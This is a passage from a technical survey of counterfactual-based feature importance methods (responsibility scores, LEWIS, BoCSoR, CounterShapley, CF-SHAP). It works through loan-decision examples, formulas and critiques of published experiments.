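Computing these probabilities exactly takes too long for most models, so Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use a generator instead. To measure necessity, they let it change only $x_j$ and ask for $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ inputs:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals found by changing only } x_j}{nN}$$

To measure sufficiency, they hold $x_j$ fixed and let the generator change everything else. If $x_j$ is enough to secure the prediction, the search should fail. Since a search can also fail with every feature free, they subtract one success rate from the other:

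$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{found with all features free}}{nN} - \frac{\text{found with } x_j \text{ fixed}}{nN}$$

Their main use for these formulas was to check LIME and SHAP, whose top-ranked features often turned out to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

The formulas are practical, but they measure something different from $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Only distinct counterfactuals count, which limits the necessity score of features with few values. A loan grade with seven levels has six alternatives, so if eight counterfactuals are requested, its necessity is at most 0.75, even if every alternative flips the prediction. With the same request, the maximum for a yes-or-no feature is 0.125. Necessity scores are therefore hard to compare between features of different types, or between studies with different numbers of requested counterfactuals.

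The gap is wider for sufficiency, because $\beta$ measures how often the prediction stays the same, while the formula measures whether a search can find exceptions. In the toy classifier, holding $x_1$ at 1 preserves the refusal in 10 of the 16 combinations of the other features, so $\beta$ is 0.625. A reliable generator asked for one counterfactual will always find one of the other six combinations, which makes the measured sufficiency 0. A generator that misses counterfactuals makes features look more sufficient than they are. On a lending dataset, the generator of Wachter and colleagues failed to find several distinct counterfactuals for many applicants, and Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues attribute its higher sufficiency scores to this failure.

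### Responsibility scores

A feature has less responsibility for an outcome when more of the other features must change before it can make a difference. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed this measure in 2004, and voting is the standard example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is fully responsible. If the result is 11 to 0, five supporters would have to switch sides before a sixth could decide the election, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

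Leopoldo Bertossi and his co-authors brought this to classifiers. As Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, define it, the score of a feature value is

$$\text{x-Resp} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the size of the smallest contingency set. A contingency set is a group of other features whose changes leave the prediction as it was, but after which changing the feature in question flips it. If changing income does nothing, changing debt and address together does nothing, and changing all three reverses the refusal, then debt and address form a contingency set for income. Income scores 1/3 unless a smaller set exists. A feature with no contingency set of any size scores 0, while one that needs no help has an empty set and scores 1.

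*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) defines the score as 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest irreducible counterfactual that includes the feature. The two definitions can disagree in models where a further change undoes a flip. In the toy classifier, $x_1$ scores 1, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ each score 1/2, and $x_5$ scores 0. These scores correct the order that counting got wrong. Giving $x_2$ ten possible partners instead of two would not change any of them, because only the size of the smallest set matters.

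Responsibility still depends on which inputs one considers possible. Bertossi uses a small decision tree which predicts that people will play tennis on a sunny day with normal humidity and a weak wind. High humidity alone flips the prediction, so humidity scores 1. Rain and a strong wind flip it together but not separately, so outlook and wind score 1/2 each. Bertossi then supposes that in some region rain never comes with a strong wind, and adds a rule excluding that combination. Only the humidity counterfactual remains, so outlook and wind now score 0, although the tree has not changed.

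The score can also be slow to compute. Bertossi proves that deciding whether a feature's score exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete even for some classifiers that run quickly, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. When Bertossi and his co-authors introduced the score in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), they limited the number of features that could change, partly for speed.

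#### Averaging over possible values

x-Resp works best with binary features. Suppose a bank records fifty occupations and would reverse a refusal for only one of them, say judge. Occupation would then score 1, exactly like a feature for which every alternative reverses the refusal. The same problem affects contingency sets, which might work with only one rare combination of values.

The generalised score, Resp, replaces the question of whether some value flips the prediction with the average effect of a random value. Let $x'$ be the query instance after changes to a contingency set $\Gamma$, with its prediction still 1, and let $x''$ be the same input with a random value for feature $j$. For this set and these changes, the score is

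$$\frac{F(x') - \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x'') \mid x''_{-j} = x'_{-j}\bigr]}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

The numerator is the probability that a random value of feature $j$ flips the prediction. Resp is the largest value of the ratio over contingency sets of the smallest possible size. If all fifty occupations are equally likely, occupation's score falls from 1 to about 0.02. In the two-feature model, x-Resp is 1 for both features, while Resp is 0.89 for one and 0.50 for the other. These Resp values equal $\alpha_{CF}$ because changing either feature alone can flip the prediction.

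However, putting the smallest set first can produce odd results. Suppose a rise in income does not reverse the refusal by itself, but any new occupation would reverse it after that rise. That combination would give occupation a score of nearly 1/2. But since becoming a judge reverses the refusal by itself, the smallest set is empty and the score stays at 0.02.

The average also needs a probability distribution over inputs. Bertossi discusses treating all inputs as equally likely, multiplying the frequencies of individual feature values, and using the frequencies of whole records in a sample. He thinks the last may capture correlations best. But the formula then needs records that match the applicant on every feature except one, and a sample with dozens of features may contain no such records.

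### LEWIS and features that influence each other

All these tests change one feature and hold the others fixed. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume features are independent, but a person who gets a degree, for example, will often earn more as well. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) describes LEWIS, a system that accounts for such effects.

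LEWIS compares two values of a feature $X$, here $x$ and $x'$, within a group of people $k$. Let $o$ be one decision and $o'$ the opposite one. Its scores are

$$\text{Nec} = \Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x, o, k)$$

$$\text{Suf} = \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x', o', k)$$

$$\text{NeSuf} = \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x},\; o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid k)$$

A subscript marks the decision a person would have received if $X$ had taken the value shown. If $x$ is a degree, $x'$ is no degree and $o$ is a loan approval, then necessity is the probability that a graduate who got the loan would have been refused without the degree. Sufficiency is the probability that a refused applicant without a degree would have been approved with one. NeSuf is the share of the whole group who would be approved with a degree and refused without one. Sufficiency in LEWIS therefore measures how often a feature value would bring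 about a decision for people who did not get it, while $\beta$ also counts people who would have got it anyway.

Anyone can run the bank's model on an altered application, but that doesn't show how much the applicant would have earned with a degree. Estimating that requires a causal model of how the features influence each other, which Wang, Galhotra and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis*, leave the user to specify. If the user omits an arrow from education to income, LEWIS will leave out the influence that education has through income.

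The causal model can also make LEWIS's scores differ from the results of every test that changes one input at a time. If a bank's model uses only savings, changing the income on an application never affects the prediction, so income has a necessity and a responsibility of 0. But LEWIS gives income a positive score if the causal diagram includes an effect of higher income on higher savings. That score correctly reflects how income affects people's chances of a loan, but it is misleading about which inputs the model uses. Anadiotis reran the experiments for *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper* and got mostly the same results, with a few differences that did not affect the conclusions. This supports the calculations, but rerunning them cannot show whether the causal diagrams were correct.

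### BoCSoR: undoing changes near the decision boundary

BoCSoR, short for Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, needs no causal diagram. It is a global score that Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), in *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, designed for brain scans, which produce thousands of correlated features. For a model with classes A and B, the procedure is:

1. Measure how far each input in class A is from its nearest neighbour in class B. Keep the inputs with the smallest distances, which lie near the decision boundary.
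2. For each of these, find several nearest neighbours in class B and place evenly spaced points on the lines leading to them. The closest point that the model puts in class B is the counterfactual.
3. Starting from the counterfactual, restore one feature at a time to its original value. If this brings back class A, the feature is relevant for that input.
4. Count how often each feature is relevant.

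Alfeo and colleagues describe the result as the frequency with which a change in one feature alone crosses the boundary. This is true only for crossings that start from the counterfactual. If a counterfactual in the toy classifier changes $x_2$ and $x_3$, restoring either one brings back the refusal, so both count as relevant, even though changing only one of them would not reverse the refusal. Every change in an irreducible counterfactual passes this test. BoCSoR is therefore closer to a change count than to a measure of necessity, though unlike a plain count it excludes spurious changes.

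It can also drop relevant features. In the counterfactual that sets all five features to 0, restoring any single feature leaves the prediction at 0, so BoCSoR finds no relevant features. The problem is milder in the two-feature model. Restoring either feature at the counterfactual (0.89, 0.98) brings back the original prediction, but at (0.88, 0.97), slightly further past the boundary, only restoring $x_1$ does. The spacing of the points in the second step can therefore determine whether a weak feature counts as relevant.

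#### Tests on synthetic and brain data

Alfeo and colleagues first generated data with five informative features and further features that combined these with increasing amounts of noise. They trained CatBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), a neural network and a Gaussian process classifier. BoCSoR and SHAP both generally gave noisier features lower scores, and the two methods' scores correlated significantly for every model. Their scores differed most for features that were strongly correlated with others.

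A second dataset contained copies of the two most important and the two least important features. BoCSoR tended to score the copied important features higher than SHAP did, and the copied unimportant ones no higher. Alfeo and colleagues take this as evidence that BoCSoR handles correlated features better. But they know only which features are informative in the data, not which ones each model used. A model that uses several copies of a feature depends less on each one, so SHAP's lower scores may describe the model correctly.

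The brain data came from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned about 1,200 healthy adults aged 22 to 35. In the emotion task, they looked at fearful faces or simple shapes. In the social task, they watched animated shapes that seemed to interact or moved at random. The features were the 30,135 correlations in activity between pairs of 246 brain regions. CatBoost identified what a person was watching with 73 percent accuracy in the emotion task and 80 percent in the social task.

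BoCSoR's scores again correlated with SHAP's but partly disagreed. In the emotion task they disagreed on the more correlated features, as before, but this pattern was not clear in the social task. In the emotion task, the connections BoCSoR ranked highest involved regions that process vision and faces, which fits earlier neuroscience. This is encouraging, but many different rankings of the 30,135 connections could fit equally well.

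The search found counterfactuals for many more inputs when it used more points on each line between neighbours. With 2 points per line, it found them for 53 percent of the boundary inputs in the emotion task and 39 percent in the social task. With 10 points, the setting Alfeo and colleagues chose, it found them for 88 and 86 percent. Inputs without a counterfactual contribute nothing to the ranking.

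| Data | SHAP (seconds) | BoCSoR (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| Synthetic, with copied features | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Brain scans, emotion task | 2,604 | 185 |
| Brain scans, social task | 2,618 | 170 |

BoCSoR was about 32 times faster than SHAP on the synthetic data and about 14 or 15 times faster on the brain data. Both methods explained the same inputs, but Alfeo and colleagues ran SHAP's general-purpose estimator. SHAP also has a much faster algorithm for tree-based models such as CatBoost, so BoCSoR's advantage on the brain data may be smaller in practice.

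#### Later tests and the extension to regression

*Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure* (Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi) compares BoCSoR with four other methods on five public datasets, using a neural network. The similarity scores give the top places in each ranking the most weight, and 1 means identical rankings. BoCSoR's similarity to SHAP ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and its similarity to permutation importance from 0.59 to 0.95. BoCSoR took 0.5 seconds and SHAP took 73 on the dataset where their running times differed most. Permutation importance took 0.7 seconds on the same dataset, so speed is a weak reason to prefer BoCSoR to it.

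The researchers also asked experts at a maker of tissue-paper machines to rate each production feature as low, medium or high in importance for the paper's bulk and strength. BoCSoR's ranking matched these ratings better than SHAP's in most comparisons, although SHAP did better for one of the three levels of bulk. The experts were rating importance to paper production, though, and a network can predict bulk from features other than those an engineer would choose.

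A regression model predicts a quantity, so it has no class boundary for a counterfactual to cross. In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino replace the counterfactual with a real data point with similar features but a very different outcome. They copy one feature at a time from this partner into the original input. The feature is relevant if the new prediction is closer to the partner's than to the original's. This version does test the effect of changing a feature alone, since it starts from the original input.

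Alfeo and Cimino compared it with DiCE's importance scores on decision trees, using 1,000 synthetic inputs and more than 440 measurements from the tissue-paper company. Fidelity is the rank correlation between a method's importance scores and the tree's built-in ones. The second measure is the share of features that a method places in the expected group, important or unimportant.

| Measure | Synthetic: BoCSoR | Synthetic: DiCE | Paper: BoCSoR | Paper: DiCE |
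|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Features in the expected group | 95% | 88% | 66% | 58% |
| Seconds | 31 | 64 | 21 | 39 |

The difference in fidelity on the paper data is large, but the other differences in accuracy are small, and most are within the reported margins of error. Alfeo and Cimino chose BoCSoR's settings by hand to do well on these measures, which favours BoCSoR unless DiCE's settings were chosen the same way.

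### Features that act together

For the toy classifier, the single-decision scores and the LEWIS scores are easy to work out by hand. The values of $\beta$ and the LEWIS scores below are calculated assuming that all 32 inputs are equally likely and that the features are causally independent. The LEWIS columns compare a feature value of 1 with a value of 0, and the decision to explain is refusal.

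| Feature | Necessity | Responsibility | $\beta$ | LEWIS necessity | LEWIS sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The unused feature $x_5$ has a $\beta$ of 0.31 because the model refuses 10 of the 32 possible applicants regardless of $x_5$. A raw $\beta$ therefore means little without comparison to this base rate.

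Low income gets the same necessity score as renting, which the bank ignores. A higher income would make no difference for this applicant because the short credit history and high debt would still lead to a refusal. LEWIS gives low income a score of 0.75 because the LEWIS score also includes other refused applicants with low incomes, three quarters of whom would have been approved with a higher income. This score describes the model better, but it doesn't explain this particular refusal.

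Suppose the bank drops the condition about security and refuses anyone with either a low income or both a short credit history and high debt. The same applicant is still refused, but no single change can reverse the decision. Every feature therefore has a necessity of 0, and a lender that relied on this test would have no principal reason to give. Responsibility is more useful here because it gives 1/2 to each of the three features involved. However, these equal scores don't show that every irreducible counterfactual changes income, along with either credit history or debt.

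Testing groups of features can reveal what the single-feature test misses. In the original toy classifier, changing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together reverses the refusal, but changing $x_3$ and $x_4$ together does not. However, a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups in all. Ranking the features from these results also requires a rule for dividing each group's effect among its members, and the best-known such rule is the Shapley value.

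## Computing Shapley values against counterfactuals

Some changes in a counterfactual do far more than others to alter the prediction. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives the example of a 20-year-old man in New York who earns $1,500 and cannot get a loan. The model would have approved him if he had been 30, earned $2,200, lived in California and been a woman. Counting the changed features gives all four equal credit, and testing them one at a time shows only that none is enough alone. Shapley values can divide the credit more finely, for one counterfactual or for a set. But the result depends heavily on which counterfactuals are used, and the main test of the method relies on strong assumptions about how people use explanations.

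### Dividing the credit for one counterfactual

Meulemeester and colleagues propose two scores. Both use the model's output, and in the loan example a higher output means the applicant is closer to approval. The algorithm for the greedy score starts from the query instance, tries each change separately, and keeps the one that raises the output most. It repeats this with the remaining changes until it has made them all, which takes only ten trials for four changes. A change's score is the rise in output when that change is added, so the scores add up to $f(c) - f(x)$, the difference between the outputs for the counterfactual $c$ and the query instance $x$.

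In the loan example, the greedy method changes sex first, which raises the output to about 0.35, and then changes state, salary and age. Salary produces the biggest jump, but only because sex and state have already changed. The greedy score therefore describes one route to approval and can be misleading about any other.

The second score, CounterShapley, averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes can be made. It is the Shapley value where the players are the counterfactual's $K$ changes and $v(V)$ is the model's output after making only the changes in $V$. These scores also add up to $f(c) - f(x)$. Sex now receives 40.6 percent of the total and salary 23.2 percent, which puts salary third, behind the state. If each change adds the same amount in any order, as in a linear model, the two scores are equal. CounterShapley needs $2^K$ model outputs, which is 16 for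 four changes but about a million for 20, so it suits sparse counterfactuals best.

The toy classifier shows the calculation in full. It has no output between 0 and 1, so in any order the entire credit goes to the change that flips the prediction. Take the counterfactual that sets $x_1$ to $x_4$ to 0, and make the changes in the order $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_4$, $x_1$. Changing $x_3$ does nothing, and changing $x_2$ then reverses the refusal, so $x_2$ gets the credit for this order. There are 24 orders in all:

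| Feature | Orders in which its change flips the prediction | Shapley value | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 14 | 7/12 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 3/12 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lack of security ($x_1$) now ranks above low income ($x_2$), correcting the reversed order that counting gave. Low income still gets some credit, unlike in the single-feature test. The score of $x_5$ would be 0 even if the counterfactual had also changed it, because changing $x_5$ never flips the prediction.

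But a different counterfactual gives a different ranking. Against the one that changes $x_1$ alone, $x_1$ scores 1 and every other feature scores 0. Against the one that changes $x_2$ and $x_3$, those two score 1/2 each and $x_1$ scores 0. Whenever a counterfactual is irreducible, the Shapley values of the prediction are equal shares like these. The applicant therefore receives one of three quite different reasons, depending on which counterfactual the generator returns.

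If SHAP's background dataset contains only the counterfactual, SHAP gives the CounterShapley scores with the opposite sign. This is because adding one of the applicant's own values to the counterfactual is the reverse of changing that value in the application, and the two steps carry the same weight in the average. The two methods therefore differ only in the background. Meulemeester and colleagues present CounterShapley as something SHAP cannot do, since SHAP compares an input with the average prediction and not with a second input, but this describes SHAP with its usual background.

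### Negative scores and unnecessary changes

CounterShapley scores are averages, so they can hide how changes combine. Meulemeester and colleagues therefore also draw a Constellation chart, which plots the model's output for every combination of changes. One of their charts, for a DiCE counterfactual on income data, shows that the prediction flips even without the change of occupation. The scores alone would not show this, because a change can get a positive score for raising the output even if the output would cross the threshold without it.

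Conversely, a change with a negative score can be necessary to flip the prediction. In data on wine quality, one change had a negative score because it usually moved the output the wrong way, yet the prediction did not flip without it. To see how this can happen, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the output starts at 0.30. Change A alone raises it to 0.45, change B alone lowers it to 0.10, and both together raise it to 0.55. B contributes −0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its score is the average, −0.05. A's score is 0.30. Skipping B because of its negative score would leave the output at 0.45, below the threshold. Meulemeester and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

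The scores can also help diagnose errors. A random forest trained on Taiwanese company data classified a company as healthy, but it went bankrupt. The counterfactual lowered the company's asset growth and raised its gross profit margin and net value per share. Asset growth received more than half of the credit, and the other two changes could not flip the prediction without it. Those two changes also look odd, since higher profits should not make bankruptcy more likely. Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected speculative gains that could not last, or may have overfitted. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an analyst can use them to decide which features to investigate.

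### Comparison with SHAP and LIME on simple models

Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with SHAP and LIME on interpretable models. The counterfactuals came from NICE, a generator that starts from an existing data point with the other prediction and improves it, for example by undoing unnecessary changes. One model, a decision tree with three decision nodes, used only three of the five available features. The table gives the share of explanations in which each feature had a nonzero score.

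| Feature | Role in the tree | CounterShapley | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Used | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Not used | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | Not used | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | Used for the first split | 44% | 100% | 100% |

LIME gave small scores to two features that the tree ignores, while CounterShapley and SHAP did not. In a logistic regression with five features, the feature with the largest weight (0.78) appeared most often in the CounterShapley explanations, and the one with the smallest weight (−0.34) appeared in about a quarter of them. In a random forest trained on three informative features and three random ones, the informative features had nonzero scores in 84, 36 and 31 percent of explanations, and the random ones in 3 to 7 percent. All three methods ranked the informative features in the same order.

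These percentages barely test the Shapley calculation itself. A CounterShapley score is normally nonzero whenever the counterfactual changes the feature, so with one counterfactual per input, the percentages essentially measure how often each feature changes across all inputs. They mostly show that NICE changes sensible features. The sizes of the scores would be a better test, but Meulemeester and colleagues decline to call any of their comparisons a quality assessment because researchers do not agree on what a correct explanation is.

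A more revealing experiment used two features and two classes arranged like the squares of a two-by-two chessboard. When the squares were equal in size, SHAP and LIME gave the horizontal feature about the same score everywhere. CounterShapley gave it a high score near the vertical boundary and a low score near the horizontal one, because NICE crosses whichever boundary is closer. Both results are reasonable, since every point's class depends on both features, and a small horizontal move is enough to change the class of a point beside the vertical boundary.

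### Scores for words and concepts

Text needs a different treatment, because a counterfactual text may replace many words and $2^K$ model outputs soon become too many. In 2023 Bhan and colleagues proposed scoring each replaced token (a word or part of a word). As *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) explains, a simple way to do this is with integrated gradients, using the original text as the starting point. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so one can move gradually from the original text $x$ to the counterfactual $c$ and add up the effect of each number along the way:

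$$h_i = (c_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x + \alpha (c - x)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum over its numbers. Like CounterShapley scores, the token scores add up to $f(c) - f(x)$, but this method makes all the changes gradually and at the same time instead of one after another. The calculation needs access to the model's gradients, and the intermediate points do not correspond to real words. The 2024 paper uses the scores to clean up toxic comments. After replacing the toxic words, the system regenerates the text using the scores as a guide, to preserve more of the original content.

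*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how well such scores predict real effects, although it scores changes inside a language model instead of words. The study used two prompts that differed in whether the user suggested that the author of a moral dilemma was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small module to edit the model's internal activity at each token, so that its next-token predictions moved towards those it would make for the other prompt. For one of the two models tested, the edits closed about 48 percent of the gap. The researchers scored the edits with integrated gradients, then removed some of them one at a time to measure their effects. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when the size of the edit was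 used as the score. Each correlation covered the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones, and separating those two groups is easier than ranking ten edits of similar importance.

#### Counterfactual texts written by language models

A large language model can also write the counterfactual text. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked a model to classify a review, rewrite it with minimal edits to flip the sentiment, and then name the words that had mattered most. They also suggest repeating this several times and scoring each word by the share of runs in which the model names it. They tested the chosen words by masking them, having the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and counting how often its classification flipped.

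Seeing the counterfactual helped a little with longer texts. The flip rate of LLaMA3-70B rose from 0.65 to 0.70 for three words from a long film review, but stayed at 0.82 for one word from a short product review. GPT-4o's largest gain was from 0.62 to 0.69. With 100 reviews per dataset, that is a difference of seven reviews, which could easily be chance. The reported rates come from runs without random sampling, so they test the choice of words, not the scores from repeated runs.

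Readers often care less about single words than about concepts such as a candidate's age or gender. In Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, the score of a concept is the average change in the model's answers when a second language model rewrites the question with another value for that concept:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

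Here $\mathbb{C}'$ contains the alternative values, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. After Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. This one swap gives a divergence of about 0.42, where 0 would mean no effect. The model's explanations never mentioned gender. The score can also register influences too small to change the preferred answer.

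Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time. ConceptX (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*) tests combinations, which makes it closer to CounterShapley. It replaces some of a prompt's content words with neutral words or antonyms and measures how similar the new response is to the original. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is kept minus the average when it is replaced, over a sample of combinations. In a steering test, edits guided by these scores shifted the sentiment of responses by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. ConceptX does not require a prediction to flip either, so its altered prompts are not counterfactuals in the strict sense.

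Rewriting only one concept can produce an unlikely text, such as a CV with thirty years of experience for a 25-year-old. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by specifying a causal model first. When one concept is changed, the concepts that depend on it change too, and a language model then writes the new text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues used these texts to check existing methods for scoring concepts on CV screening, disease detection and the prediction of workplace violence. They measured how often a method correctly ranked two changes by their effect. The best methods compared each text with similar texts from the same synthetic dataset, using representations from a model trained on that dataset, but even these left substantial room for improvement.

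### CF-SHAP: a set of counterfactuals as the background

CounterShapley's dependence on a single counterfactual is easier to accept if many counterfactuals share the work. Counterfactual SHAP (CF-SHAP), which Albini and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the ordinary SHAP calculation but replaces the background dataset with a set of counterfactuals for the query instance. Its characteristic function is

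$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_C(f,x)}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_C(f,x)$ is the set that generator $C$ produces for model $f$ and input $x$. The resulting scores equal the average of the scores against each counterfactual separately. They add up to the applicant's output minus the average output of the counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, this total is roughly the distance to the threshold, which is what a refused applicant has to make up.

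An ordinary background answers a different question, and its answer can mislead an applicant. Suppose a bank's refusal score is

$$f = 0.7 - 0.01 \times \text{income} + 0.03 \times \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 10 scores 0.55. The average person in the training data has an income of 40 and a debt of 4, while the accepted applicants most similar to this one average 50 and 9.

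| Background | Score of income | Score of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | −0.05 | +0.18 |
| Similar accepted applicants | +0.05 | +0.03 |

Compared with the training data, the applicant's income is above average, so it gets a negative score and seems to protect against refusal. Yet an income of 51 would lower the output to 0.49 and reverse the refusal. Compared with similar people who got the loan, the applicant's income is too low, and income becomes the most important feature. Both table rows are correct, but they explain why the applicant scores worse than different groups, first the average person and then people who narrowly got the loan.

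Restricting the background to people with the other prediction only partly solves the problem. The background then excludes refused applicants, but it is still the same for every applicant, and many of the people in it may have little in common with the applicant who wants an explanation. For example, a first-time borrower with a new account learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have been with the bank for decades.

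#### Which way to move a feature

A high SHAP score does not tell an applicant whether to raise or lower the feature. Two people can have similar scores for the same feature and need to move it in opposite directions. CF-SHAP therefore adds a derived trend,

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_C(f,x)}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr)$$

which is +1 if the counterfactuals have a higher value on average, −1 if they have a lower one, and 0 if the average equals the applicant's value. In the example, the trend is +1 for income and −1 for debt.

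Taking the trend from the average counterfactual works well when most counterfactuals lie in the same direction. But suppose a feature has the value 50, and half the counterfactuals have 20 while the other half have 85. Their average is 52.5, so the trend is upward, even though the lower group is closer. Raising the value to 53 would follow the trend but might not bring approval any nearer.

With the fixed background of ordinary SHAP, a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. This usually fails for CF-SHAP, because each model has its own counterfactuals. The properties that Lundberg and Lee proved still hold once the background is chosen, and fast algorithms for tree-based models still work. On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, CF-SHAP took 646 microseconds per explanation, including the search for neighbours, compared with 597 for SHAP with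 a background of the same size drawn from differently predicted inputs.

### Counterfactual-ability

To find out whether CF-SHAP gives better advice, Albini and colleagues devised a measure called counterfactual-ability. It is the negative of the lowest cost at which a person who follows an explanation can reach a different prediction:

$$\mathrm{CF}(x, \phi, \tau) = -c(x, x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\min_{\substack{x' \in A(x,\phi,\tau) \\ F(x') \neq F(x)}} c(x, x')$$

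The action set $A(x,\phi,\tau)$ contains all the inputs that someone with the scores $\phi$ and trends $\tau$ might try, and $c$ is the cost of a change. A higher value means that following the advice has a lower cost. If no input in the action set changes the prediction, the cost is infinite.

Everything then depends on what people do with an explanation, and Albini and colleagues make five assumptions:

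1. People move each feature in the direction of its trend.
2. They change only features with positive scores, since those count against them.
3. They change only the $k$ features with the highest scores.
4. The cost is the number of percentiles a feature moves. Going from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income costs 0.2, and so does the same shift in debt.
5. They divide their effort among the $k$ features in fixed proportions, either random or matching the Shapley values.

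Together these assumptions reduce the action set to a straight line. If $Q$ converts each feature to its percentile, the person can reach the points

$$Q_i(x') = Q_i(x) + \lambda\, w_i\, \tau_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of effort for feature $i$ (0 outside the top $k$) and $\lambda$ is the total effort. The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would send people away from the counterfactuals and contradict the first assumption.

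A better comparison group does not always lead to advice that is easier to follow, because Shapley values divide up a difference in output and don't measure how hard the changes are to make. In the example with income and debt, if the applicant changes only one feature, ordinary SHAP points to debt and CF-SHAP to income. Reversing the refusal takes a debt reduction of about £1,700 or a raise of £5,000. If the debt reduction moves the applicant by 5 percentiles and the raise by 10, ordinary SHAP points to the easier change.

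#### The test on three datasets

Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on data about home-equity credit lines (23 features), loans from the platform Lending Club (20) and wine quality (11). They explained up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, using each case's 100 nearest neighbours with the other prediction as counterfactuals. They compared CF-SHAP with SHAP under three ordinary backgrounds, and the strongest competitor was the background containing all training examples with the other prediction. The table compares CF-SHAP with that competitor, giving the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP's advice required smaller feature changes minus the percentage in which it required larger ones.

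| Data | Neighbours | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 1 | −8.6 | −6.4 | −18.1 | −26.7 | −31.7 |
| Home equity | 100 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Home equity | 1,000 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −13.8 | −5.0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Lending Club | 100 | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Lending Club | 1,000 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
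| Wine | 1 | −0.4 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Wine | 100 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
| Wine | 1,000 | 0.7 | −13.2 | −26.6 | −34.1 | −37.0 |

Albini and colleagues' conclusion that CF-SHAP beats the alternatives on all three datasets holds with 100 neighbours and when people may change at least two features, though the advantage is often modest. If there are no ties, a difference of 5 points means that CF-SHAP's advice required a smaller change in 52.5 percent of cases and a larger one in 47.5 percent. When people may change only the top feature, CF-SHAP loses on both lending datasets. The loss of 7.8 on Lending Club is too large to be noise with 4,000 cases, but the loss of 1.0 on the other dataset could be.

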